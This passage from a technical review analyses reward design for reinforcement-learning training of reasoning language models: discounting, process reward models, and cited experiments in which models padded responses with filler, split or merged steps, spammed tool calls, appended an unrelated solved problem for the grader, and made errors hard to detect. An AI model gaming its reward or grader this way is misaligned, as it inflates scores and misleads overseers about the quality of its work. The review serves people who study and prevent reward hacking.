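Discounting limits what a model can gain by collecting step rewards forever. Suppose γ = 0.99 per token and the model writes 20-token steps that each earn a reward of 0.9. Each reward then counts for about 0.82 times as much as the one before. An endless run of these rewards, discounted back to the first one, totals 0.9/(1 − 0.818), or about 4.9.

Discounting reduces the total reward for 1,000 tokens of these steps from 45 to 4.9. It reduces the reward for a right answer 1,000 tokens away from 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the outcome reward has even less influence than before.

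A γ closer to 1 makes this less extreme but doesn't solve it. To keep half of the outcome reward at 1,000 tokens, γ has to be about 0.9993, and the discounted rewards from an endless run of steps then add up to about 65. Step rewards arrive before the outcome reward, so any γ below 1 shrinks the outcome reward more than the step rewards.

If the algorithm trains each token on its own return-to-go, it measures the delay from that token instead of from the start of the response. The last few dozen tokens still receive most of the outcome reward, but the first few hundred tokens of a long response, where the model often settles on an approach, receive almost none.

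The designer could instead discount only the step rewards and leave the outcome reward alone. In the example, an outcome reward of 5 would then outweigh even an endless run of 20-token steps. This holds only if steps are at least 20 tokens long. If the model could earn 0.9 for every token, the discounted step rewards would approach a total of 90.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested separate discount factors (γ) for the correctness reward and a repetition penalty on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. It did not test step bonuses. A low γ made the repetition penalty more effective, presumably by concentrating it on the tokens responsible. A low γ on the correctness reward reduced performance, and the model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that didn't seem to lead to a right answer immediately. This would be expected if early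 tokens received too little credit for a success that came much later.

### Why most recipes don't discount, and what happens when they do

Yang and colleagues found γ = 1 in nearly all training frameworks and describe lower values as a largely unexplored way to control length. Developers who want shorter responses usually change the reward instead. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise observes that standard training on human preferences has not used discounting, but argues that reasoning models may need it, citing models that write long answers to questions as simple as "what is 2+3". It also suggests training one model with several discount factors, each linked to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible", so that a user could choose how much the model writes.

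The most direct test of discounting comes from Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply the correctness reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and leave a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. If p is the accuracy and L is the average length of the successful responses, the expected discounted reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

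p·[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is a range of γ just below 1 in which discounting ranks policies first by accuracy and then, among equally accurate ones, by length.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose one way of answering takes 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time, and another takes 400 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The more accurate one has the higher return at γ = 0.9999 (0.86 against 0.79) but the lower return at γ = 0.999 (0.60 against 0.72).

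In experiments on two sets of maths problems, discounting shortened responses by 13% to 22%, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the undiscounted runs. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses to grade-school problems fell from 218 to 170 tokens, and its accuracy remained at 91%. Two larger models also wrote less on four harder benchmarks, and their accuracy rose on three and fell slightly on the fourth.

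Accuracy held up partly because they chose γ from the values that preserved training accuracy, picking the one that gave the shortest responses. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. Average lengths in the main experiments were below 1,300 tokens, and a γ that is safe at that length may be far too low for longer reasoning. A γ of 0.9999 leaves 95% of the reward after 500 tokens but less than 1% after 50,000.

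Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a policy that changes too fast can collapse, so that it "learns to stop early and forgets how to reason". They limit this risk by penalising large departures from a recent version of the model.

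*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors discounting over a penalty per step because a penalty can teach the model to stop before it has solved the problem. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both methods can put accuracy first and length second, but only the penalty rewards giving up sooner, because under discounting a wrong answer earns zero whatever its length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also claims that discounting doesn't introduce misleading local optima, which is too strong given the collapse that Ayoub and colleagues describe. It acknowledges, however, that a model may fail to learn the value of a right answer if the reasoning required is too long for the chosen γ.

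Ayoub and colleagues' approach would be risky with step rewards. Their undiscounted formatting reward is harmless because the model receives it only once, at the end. If it were replaced with a PRM score for each step, the sum of those scores would grow with the length of the response, while discounting would shrink the correctness reward.

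## How does a model earn reward by padding?

Suppose that training doesn't discount and that the return is w times the outcome reward plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. By writing one more step, the model gains that step's score and loses w times whatever the step takes off its chance of a right answer. The extra step therefore pays whenever

expected score of the step > w × (drop in the chance of a right answer)

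With w = 5, a filler step that scores 0.15 raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 3 percentage points. Filler after a finished solution hardly lowers that chance, so almost any positive score is enough to raise the expected reward.

### A right answer against forty lines of filler

This example compares three responses to the same problem, with a weight of 5 on the outcome reward and 1 on the PRM's scores. Response A solves the problem in five steps that score 0.95 each. Response B gets the answer wrong, but the PRM fails to detect the mistake and also scores its first five steps 0.95 each. The response then adds 40 filler steps that score 0.15 each. Response C is response A followed by the same filler.

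| Response | Outcome reward | Five solution steps | 40 filler steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, no filler | 5 | 4.75 | – | 9.75 |
| B: wrong, with filler | 0 | 4.75 | 6 | 10.75 |
| C: right, with filler | 5 | 4.75 | 6 | 15.75 |

B beats A by a full point although its answer is wrong. A response needs 34 filler steps to outweigh a right answer, since 34 × 0.15 = 5.1. Even if the PRM detected the mistake and scored the fifth step 0.1 instead of 0.95, B's return would be 9.90, which is still higher than A's.

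If training compares the three responses as a group, the baseline is their average reward, 12.08. Only C scores above it. A, the short right answer, scores furthest below, so training lowers its probability more than that of the wrong answer. An algorithm that uses the return-to-go also discourages stopping where A stops. Ending the response there has a return of 5, while writing the filler first has a return of 11, so the end-of-sequence token becomes less probable when the solution is complete.

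C has the highest return, so padding answers and keeping them right is the better policy under this reward. But training depends on the differences in return between sampled responses, and when responses are padded, those differences come mostly from length. If one response contains 200 filler steps and another contains 400, their returns differ by 30, which is six times the reward for a right answer. Correctness then has little influence on what the model learns.

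### What happened in training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using the same weights of 5 and 1. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on maths questions with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always chose the most probable next token. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

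| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward + raw PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% |

One epoch of training with raw PRM scores cut accuracy to less than half of its starting value. Responses became much longer and had many more steps, and the steps shrank until some contained only one word or an emoji. Gao and colleagues also tried a learned model that gives one score to the whole solution. Adding that score to the outcome reward gave an accuracy of 30.57%, almost the same as without it.

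In the run with raw scores, one response to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 had a return of 146.42. The first five steps, as Gao and colleagues print them, are little more than headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", yet they score between 0.93 and 0.98. The last three steps are an emoji, the word "ready" and the word "nothing", scoring 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The five headings add 4.78 to the return, and a correct answer would add another 5. Since no step can score more than 1, the rest must have come from at least 137 other steps.

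The training objective contained a penalty that should have discouraged such text. It subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each unit by which the log-probability of the response exceeded its log-probability under the original model. A filler step that scores 0.15 still raises the total reward if training has increased the step's log-probability by less than 1.5 units, which means making it up to about 4.5 times as probable. Language models also tend to continue a repetition once it has started, so the penalty for the hundredth filler step was probably small.

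To test the scores apart from training, Gao and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards among brothers and padded it by hand. One version added nonsense such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the solution, another repeated a middle step, and a third repeated the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". The answer stayed the same, so any difference in return came from the step rewards. With raw PRM scores, the versions with nonsense or a repeated middle step had a far higher return than the original solution.

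### Why penalties and averages can still favour repetition

Gao and colleagues ran the same tests with two familiar remedies. The first is a length penalty, which subtracts an amount c from every step's score, so an extra step adds reward only if it scores more than c. With c = 0.1, filler that scores 0.15 still adds 0.05 per step. With c = 0.2, the filler loses 0.05 per step, but a copy of a sound middle step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.7. A penalty large enough to stop the copy from adding reward would also stop the original step from adding any, unless the PRM scores the copy lower. In the tests, the penalised reward still strongly favoured both the nonsense and the repeated middle step.

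(Gao and colleagues describe the penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's number. With c = 0.01, that version would stop rewarding a step worth 0.9 at the ninetieth step, which still leaves a good deal of room for padding.)

The other remedy, length normalisation, divides each score by the number of steps, so that the step rewards add up to the average score. An extra step raises the total reward if it scores above the current average. Adding nonsense that scores 0.15 therefore lowers the reward, but a model can still gain by repeating its best line. Suppose three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and a closing sentence scores 0.98. These four steps average 0.88, and twenty more copies of the closing sentence raise the average to 0.96. In the constructed tests, repeating the last sentence enough times produced a higher return than the original solution under both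 the length penalty and normalisation.

Averaging step scores limits how much a model can gain by padding. The average can't exceed 1, so padding can't outweigh a right answer worth 5. But it can still make one correct response score higher than another. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that broke simple operations into unnecessary sub-steps when an average of step scores made up 40% of the reward. Each easy sub-step counted as correct and raised the average.

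Gao and colleagues calculated the normalised scores in the accuracy table with a different operation, taken from earlier work on the DeepSeekMath model. It subtracts the mean step score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation. At first this works against filler, because filler scores below the mean and so receives a negative reward. But accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch on.

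Gao and colleagues report the instability but do not isolate its cause. A likely cause is that the mean depends on what the model writes. Any step that scores above the mean earns a positive reward each time it appears, so the model can gain by repeating it. If filler becomes common, the mean also falls until some filler scores above it. In the response about the number sequence, the emoji scored 0.20 and the two single words scored about 0.12. If responses consisted mostly of such words, the emoji would earn a positive reward.

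### Planning without solving

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar collapse with larger models and a more capable PRM. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and did slightly better than earlier PRMs on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. It gives wrong steps negative scores, which should make padding harder than it was for Gao and colleagues' model.

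They then used their method, PURE, to train three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 competition problems, sampling eight responses to each problem. Some runs used only the PRM's scores, and others used only an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. The rest combined the two, with known answers for just a tenth of the problems.

When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at the 25th update to the model, both with and without the outcome reward. By the 80th update, the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, against 39.5 for the untrained model. The outcome reward could do little to prevent this. The model had no outcome reward to lose on nine problems out of ten, so any step with a positive score increased its total reward.

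A response from training shows what the sum rewarded. The problem is to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. Cheng and colleagues give the return-to-go at each step, before any baseline is subtracted. Subtracting the next step's value from a step's own value gives that step's score.

| Step | PRM score | Return-to-go under summation |
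|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three planning steps have positive values, so training makes them more likely. All six solving steps have negative values, including the fourth, which scored 0.90 but has the later mistakes counted against it. If the response had ended after the plan, its return would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. Plans rarely contain errors that a PRM can mark down, but calculations often do, so a model that makes many mistakes gains by planning more and calculating less.

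The trained models padded their responses with steps that didn't solve the problem. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one model wrote seven steps under headings, each naming an identity to apply or an expression to simplify, but never worked out a value. Cheng and colleagues call this pattern "only thinking, not solving". This filler is harder to recognise than "Step done" because every line would be reasonable in a solution that went on to use it.

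### Is the sum to blame, or the scorer?

Cheng and colleagues identify summation as the main cause, because it lets a model raise its return by adding steps instead of improving them. Their best evidence is a comparison that changed only the rule for combining the PRM's scores. When the lowest score in a response determined the reward, the PRM-only run remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached a benchmark average of 49.3. Gao and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their Clip and Delta methods kept the PRM but bounded the total step reward, and training did not collapse.

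Later surveys have repeated this explanation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the danger as "safe" intermediate steps that raise the summed reward without contributing to a right answer. This description summarizes Cheng and colleagues' argument but adds no evidence for it.

The rival explanation is that the PRM scores filler too highly. Padding can't raise the sum of the step scores if every useless step scores zero or less. On this view, summation only amplifies the PRM's error, and other ways of combining the scores should fail too, perhaps more slowly.

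Several results fit this prediction. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the PRM-only run that used the lowest score failed at update 270, and they saw the same failure in every run of this type. The model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM gave these responses high scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the scores of a supervised PRM collapsed around iteration 30 into empty or very short responses. Summation can't explain this, because a blank response has hardly any scores to add.

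*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of padding when the reward isn't a sum of step scores. A language model judged each response as a whole, and its score of 0, 0.5 or 1 was the entire reward. A longer response couldn't collect more scores, but it could still get a higher one from the judge. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. Response length then rose sharply, and after update 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the judge's scores reached the maximum. By then the model was writing memorised filler that had nothing to do with the question.

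Tan and colleagues suggest that this started when the judge occasionally gave some credit to a long, wrong response. If that response scored above the rest of its group, training made similar responses more likely, which gave the judge more chances to make the same error. Length rose before accuracy collapsed, which fits this account, but they did not test it separately.

Repetition can also spread when it earns no extra reward. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the lowest-score rule, known answers for some problems and doubled process rewards. Around update 361, some responses that the answer checker accepted became long and highly repetitive, and four updates later training collapsed. Under the lowest-score rule, another copy of a good step neither raises nor lowers the reward, but rewarding the right answer made the whole repetitive response more probable. Giving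 such responses no credit for their answers didn't help much, because the model began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

Both explanations are partly right. When step rewards are summed, the gain from padding is the number of filler steps times their average score, and each explanation concerns one of these factors. Summation accounts for the speed of the collapse in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. It doesn't account for the later failures, or for Tan and colleagues' result, which a better scorer might have prevented. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) similarly treats errors in assigning credit and a bias towards length as two results of optimising an imperfect stand-in for good reasoning.

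The scorer was not always wrong, however. Gao and colleagues write that their PRM failed to recognise meaningless repetition as poor, yet it gave the nonsense steps in the number-sequence response only 0.12 to 0.20 out of 1. That was stricter than its training labels, which came from the completion method and counted a step as correct if any of eight completions reached the right answer. Under that rule, "Step done" after a finished solution would probably have been labelled correct. The problem with those steps was the scale, whose lowest score is zero, so even a bad step earns some reward. But the scorer did misjudge the headings it scored above 0.93.

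The models in these collapses all had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Gao and colleagues cite limited computing resources and say larger models could help verify their methods. A larger scorer might well recognise filler better, but a larger policy would also have more ways to produce filler that looks useful.

### Padding in other tasks and in agents that use tools

Other developers have since encountered padding outside maths, sometimes without using a PRM. *Chart-RVR* (2025), on models that answer questions about charts, describes a reward for longer reasoning. Smaller models sometimes earned it by adding line breaks or repeating identical steps, which could lead to a training collapse from which the model never recovered. The reward was for length itself, so filler could earn it without a scorer wrongly rating it as good reasoning.

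*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of answers and rewards it for matching critiques written by people. At first the reward depended on recall, the share of the human critiques that the model reproduced. The model wrote far too many critiques, since an extra one could raise recall but never lower it. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalizes unmatched critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. If each copy of a good critique counted as another match, copies would have diluted the bad ones, in the same way that repeated closing sentences can raise an average.

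For agents that use tools, a step is often a call to a search engine, a database or some other program, so padding means making unnecessary calls, which also use up a limited number of turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a fixed weight on its process reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped without giving a final result. Each call near the turn limit can leave the agent unable to finish, so the break-even rule is harder to satisfy there than after a finished maths solution. The agent still made too many calls, which suggests that the process reward was too large relative to the outcome reward, or that the agent had not learned to anticipate the limit.

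In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average. They list "tool spamming" and failure to finish among the problems their various reward designs caused. One design rewards the share of the required tools that the agent has called, so an agent that is unsure which tools are required can only gain by trying more. This reward also ignores the final answer, so the agent has no incentive to write one. A stricter design compares the whole list of calls with a reference list, so repeated and unneeded calls lower the reward.

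A flawed scorer can reward padding in these tasks too. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) considers a process reward, partly judged by a language model, for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent can get a good score from the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

Step rewards that are easy to earn can shorten responses as well as lengthen them. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) compared several rewards for an agent that operates websites. With partial credit for every component of an action, the agent learned to repeat the most common click, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. With a coarser form of partial credit, it kept generating actions after the tag that should have ended its output. Training was more stable with a sparse reward.

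*OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgement is right. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded without that condition, and too little when the reward for tool use was removed, leaving only the outcome reward.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) in effect follows the break-even rule. An agent receives 1 for success or −1 for failure, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, capped at 1 in total. Without the cap, a failed attempt with 21 pointless calls would earn more than a success with none. With the cap, a failed attempt earns at most 0, while a success with no calls earns 1. The bonus still favours extra calls among successful attempts, so one with ten calls earns 2 and one with three earns 1.3.

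## What happens when the model decides where one step ends and the next begins?

Padding requires extra text, but a model that marks its own step boundaries can also change its reward by dividing the same content into more steps (step splitting) or joining it into fewer (step merging). Adding a blank line or an extra pair of tags is enough to split a step. Neither change risks making a right answer wrong, so the model benefits from even a small reward for it. A limit on response length does little to prevent this, because splitting and merging barely change the length.

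### One solution, three ways of adding up

Suppose a solution has five steps and the fourth is wrong. One scorer gives each correct step 1 and each wrong step 0. A second scorer estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. Its estimate is 0.3 at the prompt and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 after the five steps. The table shows the reward for the same text without discounting. The first two formulas use the first scorer, and the potential differences use the second.

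| Division of the text | Sum of scores | Mean score | Sum of potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 4 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| Each correct step split in four (17 steps) | 16 | 0.94 | −0.1 |
| Everything in one step | 0, or 1 if the scorer misses the error | 0, or 1 if the scorer misses the error | −0.1 |

When step rewards are summed, splitting a solution into more steps multiplies the reward. With Gao and colleagues' weight of 5 on the outcome reward, a fully correct solution in five steps would get a total reward of 10, while this wrong solution gets 16 after splitting. This fits the one-word steps in their run with raw PRM scores.

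Splitting correct steps raises the mean step reward because wrong steps become a smaller share of the total. If a solution has k correct steps and m wrong ones, splitting each correct step into s parts raises the mean from k/(k + m) to sk/(sk + m). Merging wrong steps has a similar effect. With four correct steps and two wrong ones, merging the wrong ones raises the mean from 0.67 to 0.80. A solution without errors gains nothing from either change.

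Potential differences add up to 0.2 − 0.3 in every row, since extra boundaries only add terms that cancel. This requires the estimate for a given text to stay the same however the model divides it, which might not be exactly true of a PRM that takes line breaks as input. It also requires γ = 1, since discounting per step makes the total depend on the number of steps again.

If the potential is a PRM's score for the latest step, the model can also gain by putting a safe closing line such as "The answer is 110" in its own step, unless the terminal potential is zero.

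Dividing the response into steps differently changes which tokens get the credit or blame, although the total reward stays the same. With five steps, the return-to-go is −0.1 at the first step, −0.5 at the faulty fourth step and 0 at the fifth. With everything in one step, every token gets −0.1, so the penalty on the faulty part is only a fifth as large. Merging the steps doesn't raise any policy's total reward, but the model learns less from each response.

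Very small steps have a drawback too, because the differences between neighbouring estimates can be mostly noise. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, measured a model's uncertainty by its *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They tested whether the fall in entropy from one step to the next could distinguish correct steps from the first wrong step in a solution. This fall is a potential difference, where the potential is minus the entropy. Across five models and four sets of maths problems, it did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 to 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was clearer over whole solutions, as correct ones generally ended with lower entropy than incorrect ones. The solutions came from other models, however, and a trained PRM may be less noisy than entropy.

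### Splitting in the ScalePRM experiments

The most detailed experiments on both exploits are in *ScalePRM*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, first learned from 113,000 worked solutions to put each step inside a pair of tags, so it decided where each step began and ended. It was then trained with a method called GRPO on 17,000 maths problems, generating 16 responses to each. Under GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the 16 responses, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

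The scorer was another language model. It wrote a short justification and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, then a final verdict y on the whole solution, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. None of its rewards used known answers. The researchers compared four ways of turning these verdicts into training signals:

- *Process-Aware*: the reward is y, and the step verdicts influence it only because the scorer writes them before the final one.
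- *Step-Augmented*: the reward is 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y, where k of the n steps are correct.
- *Selective Advantage*: each token starts with the Process-Aware advantage A. A token keeps it if A is zero or positive and its step is correct, or if A is negative and its step is incorrect. All other tokens get 0.
- *Global Step-Reward*: each of a solution's K steps earns +1/K if correct and −1/K if incorrect. The method subtracts a mean μ from each step's reward, divides by a standard deviation σ and adds up the results from the current step to the end. This sum has a weight of 0.2, and the Process-Aware advantage has a weight of 0.8.

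The reward also required the response to contain one answer tag and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. Without this rule, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its response, and the scorer graded that problem instead of the real one. Training rewards then rose to the maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell almost to zero.

| Reward | What happened to the number of steps | Average accuracy |
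|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | No exploit reported | 41.13% |
| Step-Augmented | Rose together with the reward | Lowest of the four |
| Selective Advantage | Kept growing without a step penalty | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | Fell to one without a penalty | 41.19% |

The accuracies are averages over MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition. The figures for the last two rewards presumably come from runs with a penalty, since the paper describes the exploits of these rewards as happening without one. The paper gives no formula for the penalties, but the two must differ, because Selective Advantage needs a penalty for extra steps and Global Step-Reward needs one for too few.

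Selective Advantage's lead over Process-Aware is weak evidence because it amounts to fewer than three of the 60 AIME problems. The paper's main results table also lists Process-Aware scores of 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests, which average 45.1% instead of 41.13%, so the numbers seem to come from different evaluations. The comparison does show that a reward with no separate step term was competitive with the three that had one.

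One printed example shows the unnecessary sub-steps that the Step-Augmented reward encouraged. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model reached the right answer, 70, in 19 steps at training step 80, but took 39 steps to reach it by training step 270. The earlier solution converts the two numbers to base 10 in two steps, while the later one uses nine, including one that only states that 17 in base b "represents a number in base b".

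The longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the scorer marks only that one step incorrect, the step average is 38/39, or 0.97. The same mistake in a 19-step solution would give an average of 18/19, or 0.95.

Even small gains from splitting steps can matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the opening example, splitting raises the mean from 0.80 to 0.94, which adds less than 0.06 to the Step-Augmented reward after the 0.4 weight is applied. But suppose the scorer rejects all 16 answers to a hard problem, and half of the responses have the split version while half have the unsplit one. The split responses then get an advantage of +1 and the unsplit ones −1, as large as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. The model can therefore learn mainly about the number of steps on problems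 it can't solve yet.

Selective Advantage has no average to inflate, so the model came to split steps for a different reason. The scorer had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, which *ScalePRM* describes as cancelling the selective mechanism. The formula only lowers the probability of steps marked incorrect, so a wrong solution with no marked steps is not penalized. Suppose long solutions are right half the time, with an advantage of +1 when right and −1 when wrong. If the scorer finds no faulty steps in the wrong ones, their −1 becomes 0, and the long solutions average +0.5. Short solutions with the same accuracy average less because the scorer finds their mistakes. The model therefore benefits from making its work hard to check, and adding steps is one way to do that.

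### Merging, and a baseline that charges for every step

Global Step-Reward instead led the model to put entire solutions inside a single pair of step tags after some initial training without a penalty.

*ScalePRM* attributes this to the division by K. A one-step solution earns a "perfect" step reward of 1/1, while each step of a longer solution earns a diluted reward of 1/K. But a correct K-step solution earns K of these rewards, which always add up to 1, so dilution can't by itself explain why training would favor fewer steps.

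Subtracting the mean can explain it. The method subtracts μ once for each step, so a fully correct solution has a total, counted from its first step, of

(K × 1/K − K × μ)/σ = (1 − Kμ)/σ

If μ is positive, every additional step lowers this total. With μ = 0.1, for example, a solution in one step totals 0.9/σ, one in five steps totals 0.5/σ, and one in twenty totals −1/σ. An ordinary baseline is subtracted from the return once, which shifts all responses to a prompt equally. Here μ is subtracted at every step, so the amount subtracted depends on how many steps the model divides its response into.

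μ also depends on the group, since it is the mean reward of all steps in the group's solutions. If every solution is fully correct and the average number of steps is K̄, then μ = 1/K̄ and the total becomes (1 − K/K̄)/σ. Solutions with fewer steps than average gain probability and those with more lose it. As the average falls, solutions need even fewer steps to gain probability, and this continues until every solution has one step.

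A group of fully correct solutions, half with 8 steps and half with 12, shows how strong this pressure can be. The solutions average 10 steps, so μ = 0.1. The step rewards are 1/8 and 1/12, which gives a σ of only about 0.02. Summed from the first step, the normalized rewards come to 0.2/σ, or about +9.8, for the 8-step solutions and −9.8 for the 12-step solutions. After multiplying by the weight of 0.2, the difference is still almost 4. The Process-Aware part contributes nothing here because all the answers are right and have the same reward, so only the number of steps distinguishes these solutions in training.

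If most steps in a group are incorrect, μ is negative and the per-step penalty becomes a bonus, so the same formula favours splitting. A model that starts out weak could therefore be pushed towards more steps at first and fewer later.

The scorer further encouraged merging steps. When the model put a whole solution in one pair of tags, the scorer tried to divide it into implicit steps and usually marked the first one correct, so the model received a positive verdict while keeping K at 1. The scorer should have judged the whole solution as a single step and marked it incorrect if it contained any error. Correcting the baseline would remove the penalty per step but not this leniency. If only the scorer were made stricter, fully correct solutions would still be penalized for each step.

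The formula comes from RL Tango, an earlier method by Zha and colleagues (2025). *ScalePRM* describes the collapse as a hidden vulnerability of such methods, but it isn't inevitable. The same paper lists a score of 82.4% on MATH-500 for RL Tango's own 7-billion-parameter model, close to the paper's own results. RL Tango trains the scorer alongside the model, which may have helped.

### One very long step

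Cheng and colleagues encountered the same problem earlier in 2025 while developing PURE. Because the lowest step score in a response determines its process return, splitting a sound step into equally sound parts should earn no extra reward. But one version used a step-level baseline, which subtracted, for each step of a response, the average process reward per step in the other responses to the same problem.

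If a response has a process return of G and S steps, and the others average b per step, its total is G − S·b. Suppose every response has a process return of 0.6 and the others have ten steps each, so that b = 0.06. The totals are:

| Steps in the response | Process return | Subtracted baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

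The model learned to write a single step with a very large number of tokens. PURE ended each step at a blank line, so the model only had to avoid blank lines. In the printed example, the problem asks for the length of the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The response places the corners on a grid in a way that makes one of the equal sides 32, works through many lines of arithmetic and ends with √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. With separate steps, the PRM could have scored the misplaced corner separately, but it could only give one score to the entire solution.

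Cheng and colleagues describe this baseline as biased against the number of steps. As with μ, that is true when the average b is positive. Their PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, so if the lowest scores in a group are mostly negative, b is negative and responses with more steps score higher. The move to a single step suggests that b was usually positive during that run. However, they describe the failure and give an example without reporting measurements.

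PURE's remedy was a token-level baseline. Each token's advantage is its return-to-go minus a single number B, which is based only on the other responses to the same problem. To calculate B, PURE adds up the return-to-go at every token in each of the other responses, divides each sum by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens and averages the results. A response of 1,000 tokens with a return-to-go of 0.6 throughout contributes 0.6 × 1,000/8,192, or about 0.07.

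PURE, however, subtracts B from a token's return-to-go only once, no matter how many steps follow. The first token gets 0.6 − B whether the response has one step or twenty, provided that the lowest score is the same. B also doesn't change when the response's step boundaries change. Dividing by the fixed maximum rather than by each response's length was meant to avoid a length bias. It makes B low compared with typical returns, which may make training noisier but doesn't reward any particular number of steps.

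The new baseline removes the penalty for extra steps, but a model can still hide an error in a long block if the PRM scores long blocks too leniently, as the scorer in *ScalePRM* did.

### Boundaries that the model doesn't draw

The other approach is to take the choice of boundaries away from the model. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM in a way that allows this, as a function that takes a whole response and returns a list of steps with their rewards. Under this definition, the PRM divides the text as well as scoring it. If a prompt tells the model to mark its steps, the PRM can use those marks but doesn't have to.

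The simplest rule is to cut the text after a fixed number of tokens. Wei and colleagues divided existing solutions at blank lines when they measured entropy, but switched to 50-token chunks for training. They write that blank lines were unreliable because a model that was still exploring could produce irregular formatting. Training needs stable boundaries because the reward depends on an average over chunks. For each chunk, the method takes the highest entropy from that chunk to the end of the reasoning. It then averages these values, and a lower average earns a higher quality score. Only responses with a correct answer receive the reward.

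Suppose the model drew the boundaries itself and wrote three steps with entropies of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.47. The model could lower the average to 0.33 by splitting the confident last step into four, which would raise its quality score from about 0.84 to 0.89. With fixed chunks, line breaks don't affect the average, so the model would have to write three more chunks of confident text, or 150 tokens, to get the same result.

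With fixed chunks, a model can therefore add steps only by padding, which takes more tokens than splitting and is easier to detect. In the opening example, raising the share of correct steps from 4 out of 5 to 16 out of 17 took only a few line breaks. If each step were a 50-token chunk, the same increase would take 12 extra correct chunks, or 600 tokens. A sum of scores would still reward those tokens, so the choice of boundaries can't replace a sound rule for combining the scores.

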